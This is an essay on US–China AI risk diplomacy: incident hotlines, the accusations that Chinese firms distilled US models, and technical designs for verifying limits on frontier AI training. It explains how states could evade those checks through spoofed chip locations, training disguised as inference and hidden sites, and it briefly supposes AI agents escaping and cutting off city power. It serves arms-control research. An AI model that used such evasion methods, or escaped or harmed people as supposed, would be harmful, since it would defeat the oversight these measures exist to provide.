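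### Calls that went unanswered

Even a well-designed hotline works only if someone answers it. The Washington–Moscow hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a written text and time to translate it. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that they would find any fault before a crisis. The line worked when both leaders needed it in 1967.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. The two countries agreed on one for their presidents in 1998 and another for their defence ministries in 2008. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident. President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin until a week later. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001,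 US diplomats again spent hours trying to get someone in Beijing to respond. The defence line was already in place when the Chinese military refused Lloyd Austin's call about the balloon in 2023.

These failures were mostly political rather than technical. Chinese officials are often reluctant to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, and refusing a call is also a way to express anger. Some Chinese strategists have argued that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. China was also not the injured party in every case, since the balloon was Chinese. If an American AI agent cut off power in a Chinese city, Beijing might be unwilling to talk when Washington most needed to explain.

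This is a good reason to separate the first response from politics. A duty officer could have standing permission to confirm receipt of a warning and pass on technical details without waiting for the leadership. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, calls for the two governments to develop "a habit of talking". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). At that summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

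The United States and China could begin with something harmless, such as a daily test message or advance notice of large cyber exercises that use AI agents. Russia kept sending missile notices after it invaded Ukraine, which supports this approach. Staff would know that the line worked and that a real person was at the other end, though this would not guarantee an answer in a crisis.

### The distillation accusations

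Twelve days before Bessent proposed the warning system, three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. According to Lim and Kok, the agencies added that the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and China called the accusation groundless.

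Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already made this complaint in a White House memo before the May summit, accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The dispute could weaken the incident channel. A useful warning explains how a model escaped and what it did afterwards, and some of those details could help a competitor copy the model or a spy attack its developer. American companies will want to remove them, but they are also what would persuade China that an incident was an accident. The accusation that Beijing knew about the copying adds to the problem, because officials who think a government lied about distillation are less likely to believe it about an intrusion.

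China has its own reasons for distrust. The United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. China has also objected to safety measures that could keep it from catching up.

Even so, the two governments agreed on the channel less than three weeks after the distillation accusation. Sun's plausible explanation is that such a mechanism requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Harjani agrees that the mechanism is readily achievable but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively, and expects little change in the competition itself.

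Chen thinks later sessions could take up distillation and AI weapons. They probably should, but the incident channel ought to have its own agreement and staff. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks with the United States. If the channel depends on the wider dialogue, a dispute over distillation or chips could shut it down in the same way.

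## Designs for verifying a US–China agreement on AI

The incident channel, if it ever works, will carry warnings. It won't let Washington or Beijing check whether the other has stopped an activity, and so far neither has promised to stop any. An agreement to limit dangerous AI development would be arms control, and each government would have reasons to cheat. But the two countries could build and test tools to detect cheating before agreeing on any limit, and doing that together would itself be a confidence-building measure.

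On November 24, 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, twelve American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. They argue that the US and China could cooperate on more cross-border risks if each were more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They aim to prepare for more capable AI systems that "may require more ambitious approaches to managing risk", but they do not propose a treaty.

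### From a goal to a claim

An inspector cannot check the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", which appears in China's account of the September summit. Shih and colleagues therefore examine how governments could turn such principles into concrete claims.

Suppose the two governments decided that keeping control meant testing every very large model before its developer released it. They would have to define "very large", perhaps as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law. The United States might then claim that its companies had trained three such models this year and that all three had passed. China would want evidence on four points, which correspond to the four parts of the problem in Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND:

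- the three models really came from the training runs that the companies described;
- they really got the test results that the companies reported;
- the country's known data centres did no other large training;
- there are no hidden data centres, and no large collections of chips scattered across small sites.

An auditor with good access could establish much of this for the models a company has declared. Undeclared work is harder to find, and two rival states would worry about it most.

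An agreement can also fail to achieve its goal even when the claims made under it are true. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect proof that a model stayed below some number of operations would not show that the number is closely related to the danger. A model just under the limit might be more dangerous than one above it if its developer had better methods.

The difficulty of verification also depends on which claim is being checked. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, gives three examples: that a data centre is only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones, that it is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that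 checking for inference alone could support a joint pause on training, while checking the training itself is probably harder but would allow some of it to continue. Lui warns against relying mostly on the easier option. One reason for caution is that much of modern training consists of a model producing answers and learning from the good ones, so a large part of it looks like inference.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking a claim: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Most tools that other researchers have designed fit one of these reasonably well. Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers provide oversight. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are proof-based. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* suggested that proofs of which model gave an answer could help verify pacing rules. Sensors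 and network equipment are infrastructure.

| Method | What it could catch | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips missing from a declared site | Could start at once if governments let inspectors in |
| Chips report their own location | Chips that someone has moved to another region | Needs new or added hardware that a state can't tamper with |
| Power sensors | Training in a data centre that claims to do only inference | Laboratory tests |
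| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't match the declared work | A pilot on one rack of chips |
| Limits on data flow | Nothing directly, but they keep small groups of chips from joining a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running samples of the work | False records of a training run | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Needs legal protection but little technology |
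| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret purchases and plans | Governments already do it |

Baker and colleagues think that some of these methods, if fully developed, could each verify compliance on their own. Countries would still want to use several, because a country trying to cheat would then have to defeat all of them.

### What nuclear inspectors could and couldn't see

The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to accept close inspection. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Underground tests were the kind that required intrusive verification, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Meanwhile, a Pentagon research programme called Project Vela was developing satellites and seismic instruments to detect explosions from far away.

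In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had strengthened its verification rules. In 1988 each had invited the other's scientists to its test site to measure an explosion. Amodo cites this Joint Verification Experiment, along with Project Vela, as a model for AI. The order of events is also relevant to AI, because the measuring equipment and the joint trial came before the treaty took effect.

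Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors set up a permanent post outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could x-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile, so they could check whether banned missiles were leaving the factory without touring the production line. They stayed for about two decades under successive treaties.

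Inspectors do not yet have a tool that shows what AI chips are being used for. They can recognise a missile by sight, but they can learn almost nothing by looking at a computer, because its chips look the same whether they are running a model for customers or training one that the agreement prohibits.

### Counting chips and adding up their work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory. Inspectors would then visit each declared data centre, count the chips there and install cameras to make sure no chips leave.

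Checking chips' locations remotely might one day reduce the need for site visits. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres of the server. However, anyone who extracts the chip's secret signing key can have another device reply from the expected location while the chip is used elsewhere.

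Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can use compute accounting. They calculate how much computation the chips could have done, subtract the amount they have verified, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100), could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day training run. This assumes that training uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, because they spend much of their time waiting for data (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). A secret site with 1,000 of the same chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is 4 per cent of the larger run and about an eighth of California's threshold.

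A small hidden site therefore can't quickly reproduce a frontier training run. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 8,000 hidden chips. A large data centre whose existence is known is a bigger problem. If the one in the example reported serving customers for 90 days but spent 30 of those days training, it would reach 10²⁶ operations without moving any chips.

The count also has to be very accurate. In a country with two million AI chips, an error of half a per cent would leave 10,000 unaccounted for. Those chips could do 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, which is more than the threshold.

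### Measuring power and traffic

An inspector could check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing by measuring the electricity they draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the outside of the cable to record 23.4 hours of current flowing to an AI chip. A detector trained only on permitted work, in this case inference and idling, raised an alarm at anything else, so it didn't need examples of forbidden training or of ways to hide it.

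Kimpson then tried five ways of disguising training. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training. When training alternated with declared inference, the method detected all 188 training episodes, half of them within three seconds. This is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult against a determined state.

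However, the method depends on an honest first recording. If the operator leaves out idling, the detector raises an alarm almost constantly when the chip is idle, so the omission is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal and later miss it with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would have to control the recording, which requires knowing what the chip was running.

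False alarms would also add up. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with one detector each would give inspectors more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and a real system would combine readings from many chips, but somebody still has to show that combining them works for a whole building.

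Network taps could provide more detail. They copy the data that chips send one another so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. Amodo is testing taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Governments could fit some versions to existing chips, though Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chip.

A simpler idea is to restrict the traffic instead of analysing it. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than is needed to send text answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. If the outside connection were limited to one megabyte a second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would come to two terabytes and take 23 days to send. Stealing the model's weights through the same connection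 would take just as long. Newer training methods exchange updates much less often and compress them, so the limit would have to be strict. It would also hinder services that produce video.

### Re-running random parts of a training run

A company could declare a training run and still lie about it, for example by leaving forbidden data out of its records. An inspector can check the declaration by rerunning part of the training.

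During the training run, the company regularly saves the state of the model and publishes a hash of each saved state. Afterwards, the inspector chooses segments of the run at random. For each segment, the company supplies the saved state at the start, the code and the data. A trusted computer repeats the calculation and checks whether the result matches the state the company recorded at the end of the segment.

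If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An inspector who checks 300 therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. With 100 segments, the chance is 63 per cent. The length of the run doesn't affect these figures, but the share of false segments does. If only one segment in a thousand is false, an inspector who checks 300 has just a 26 per cent chance of finding a false one, and would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.

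The amount of computing needed for the check depends on how many segments the company divides the run into. If a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations has 30,000 segments, repeating 300 of them means redoing 1 per cent of the work, which would keep 1,000 chips busy for 90 days. If it has three million segments, the same chips could repeat 300 in under a day. But the company would have to save the model's state a hundred times as often, and each save takes up many terabytes for a very large model.

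Several problems remain. Chips doing the same calculation can get slightly different results because they may add numbers in a different order. The inspector has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide violations within them. Baker and colleagues say tests are also needed to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The biggest obstacle may be finding a computer for the re-run, since neither side would trust the other's. Baker and colleagues propose small groups of computers that both sides jointly guard, but nobody has yet built one that both governments accept.

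Re-running also checks only declared work, so a company that kept honest records of one run and no records of another would pass.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal activity that sensors miss. Training a frontier model in secret would involve engineers, suppliers and electricians, any of whom might talk. In a hypothetical case where 200 people know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. With only 20 people, the chance falls to 18 per cent. In practice, a government would choose people who were more loyal than average for a secret project and watch them more closely. AI will also reduce the number of people such projects need, since models already write most of the code at some companies.

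Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", but Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of both unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how well they lie. The more cautious view seems right for a state that can threaten an engineer's family, though it may be too pessimistic about private companies, whose employees change jobs often.

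Whistleblower programmes need the least new technology of any means of verification, but they do need legal support. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also counts whistleblower protection among the means of verification. Today, an American who told the Chinese government about a secret data centre could go to prison, as could a Chinese engineer who told the US government. An agreement would have to name a body to which both could report, limit what they may disclose and probably offer them somewhere else to live. Weapons inspectors have long used interviews, but Baker and colleagues caution that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology.

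Intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without the other country's permission. But a government can rarely show its evidence without exposing how it got it, so other countries may not believe its accusations.

### The Glass Perimeter

Much of this depends on a computer that both sides trust, which may be impossible to build. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can plant a back door by slightly changing the impurities in the silicon, without altering the visible layout. In years of arms-control talks, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. Enclaves that depend on American chips have the same problem.

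A 2026 draft design by Naci Cankaya, known as the Glass Perimeter, lets each side trust only its own electronics. All data entering or leaving a data centre passes through glass fibre. An optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, divides the light so that each side gets a copy of the data. Where the two sides' machines have to exchange messages, one flashes a light and the other reads it with a sensor, so no wire connects them.

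For a data centre that answers customers' questions, the check would work like this:

1. The inspecting country keeps a computer in the building. It receives a copy of everything the data centre sends out and computes hashes of it.
2. This computer may send home only the hashes and a signature. Each message goes through the operator, who has computed the same hashes and can make sure that nothing else is hidden in it.
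3. The operator keeps the customers' questions for an agreed time, with a brief description of each.
4. The inspecting country picks some hashes to audit, at random or because something looks odd. The operator sends the matching question and the model's weights to a sealed room in the building.
5. There, each side's own computer repeats the calculation and compares the new hash with the original. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

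The operator can give the inspector's computer access to its secrets because that computer has no way to send them out. The inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's chips, because the inspector's computer repeats the work independently. Both parties can examine the glass, walls and cables, which are much simpler than a processor with billions of transistors.

The same statistics apply as for re-running. After 300 random audits without a failure, the inspector can be 95 per cent sure that less than about 1 per cent of the traffic breaks the rules. In a building with 100,000 chips, though, 1 per cent is the work of 1,000 chips, so this check could miss as much computing as the hidden site in the earlier example. Ten thousand audits without a failure would lower the limit to 0.03 per cent, or the work of 30 chips.

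Cankaya's design is still a draft and has several gaps. It works best for inference, where each question has a clear beginning and end. In training, thousands of chips work on one long calculation, and repeating part of it could occupy the whole data centre. Training methods in which separate groups of chips rarely communicate might let an inspector audit one group at a time, but this is speculative. The hashes also have to match exactly, so the operator must set up its machines to give the same answer every time, which may slow them down.

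A more basic gap is that the splitter captures only what crosses the boundary, so an operator could train a forbidden model inside the building without sending anything out. The inspector would also need to count the chips and compare the outgoing answers with what those chips could have produced. Guards would have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk. When a hash doesn't match, somebody has to decide whether it was a fault or a violation. The two countries could give that job to a neutral third party's computer or to a team of people, but they would have to agree on which beforehand.

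### Hidden sites and cheaper training

A country could evade such an agreement by hiding some of its chips. With their cooling and other equipment, 1,000 H100s use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, so a satellite would be unlikely to distinguish their building from an ordinary warehouse. Tracking chips from the factory is a better defence, but it began too late to cover those already sold or smuggled. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories to keep an accurate count, and China would want the same access to the factories that supply the United States.

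Hidden chips become more dangerous as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before, then after two years the 1,000 hidden chips could train a model as capable as one that takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations now. A secret site that was harmless when the two governments signed the agreement would then violate it in effect, though not formally.

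Scher and Thiergart warn that small sites with, for instance, 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their designs to the use of thousands of chips for several months, which spares universities and small firms but leaves a gap for training runs split among sites below that threshold.

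The two governments could lower the threshold over time, which would bring more sites under inspection. They could also try to slow the research that makes training cheaper. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. However, sensors cannot detect ideas worked out on a whiteboard. Counting chips can probably support an agreement that lasts a few years, but a permanent one would depend increasingly on people willing to disclose restricted research.

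### Open weights

The best open models come from China, and inspectors can't recall a model once a company has published its weights. Thousands of people can then run it or train it a little further on equipment far too small to inspect. Checking which model a data centre is running is also much less useful if the forbidden model is available everywhere.

Verification can still cover the period before a model's weights are published. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, so the agreement could require the developer to declare the training run and complete agreed tests before releasing the weights. Published models are easier to test than secret ones because the other country can download them and test them without an enclave. Political agreement would be harder to reach, because China would be restricting a type of release that has served its companies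 well, and the United States has far fewer leading open models to restrict in return.

### Inspection as a cover for spying

An inspector in a data centre might steal an AI model, which would be worth far more to a rival than a look at a missile during an arms inspection. Even without theft, counting chips would reveal to each country how much computing power the other has. Many data centres also serve armies and intelligence agencies, which would want to keep inspectors out, but exempting those sites would make it easy to cheat there.

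The usual reply to concerns about exposing secrets is that cryptography can let an inspector get an answer without seeing the secret information behind it. An article in Lawfare makes this argument for checks between the United States and China. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's centre for international security, makes a similar argument from the Chinese side.

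Proofs and enclaves are both sound in principle, but today's proofs are too slow for the largest training runs, and today's enclaves might not withstand an attack by a state. The Glass Perimeter may be the better option because it relies on inspecting simple objects, though it still puts a foreign computer in the building with a copy of every answer customers receive.

Baker and colleagues also warn that a device that checks a chip can often switch it off, so whoever controls the device could disable another country's AI industry in an unrelated dispute. They recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown and limiting inspection to very large uses of computing power. After the recent export controls, Beijing would probably insist on at least these safeguards.

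A country could also refuse access and blame the risk of spying. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from nuclear inspections, under which other states may presume that a government that won't cooperate is breaking the agreement.

### How long the tools would take

Estimates of readiness vary with the definition of verification. Even under pessimistic assumptions, the University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, and that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart agree that verification is likely feasible, even at short notice, if governments grant enough access, but write that most of the methods they studied need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that states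 could evade the methods that use chips, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, and work with officials and companies.

A few years is a long time compared with the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared, in September, that AI agents could take over the internet. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, points out that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the two countries turn the data centres back on. Checking that a building uses no electricity is much easier than checking that it uses electricity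 only for permitted work, so the strictest agreement is the easiest to verify, but it also requires both countries to give up the most.

The field is small but growing. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the field's builders as a small group of engineers. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), held in May by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, drew more than 100 people to discuss sensors, re-running, enclaves and proofs. Amodo describes a more demanding test at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes its findings, including the failures.

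Trials like these would reassure Beijing more if Chinese engineers took part. China has little reason to allow a monitor into its data centres if only Americans have built and attacked it, and the same is true of the United States and a Chinese monitor. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They could start with the lowest-risk option, a few racks in each country running an open model that contains no secrets. Each side would install its own sensors and then try to fool the other side's. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests before either government was ready to bring the treaty limiting those tests into force.
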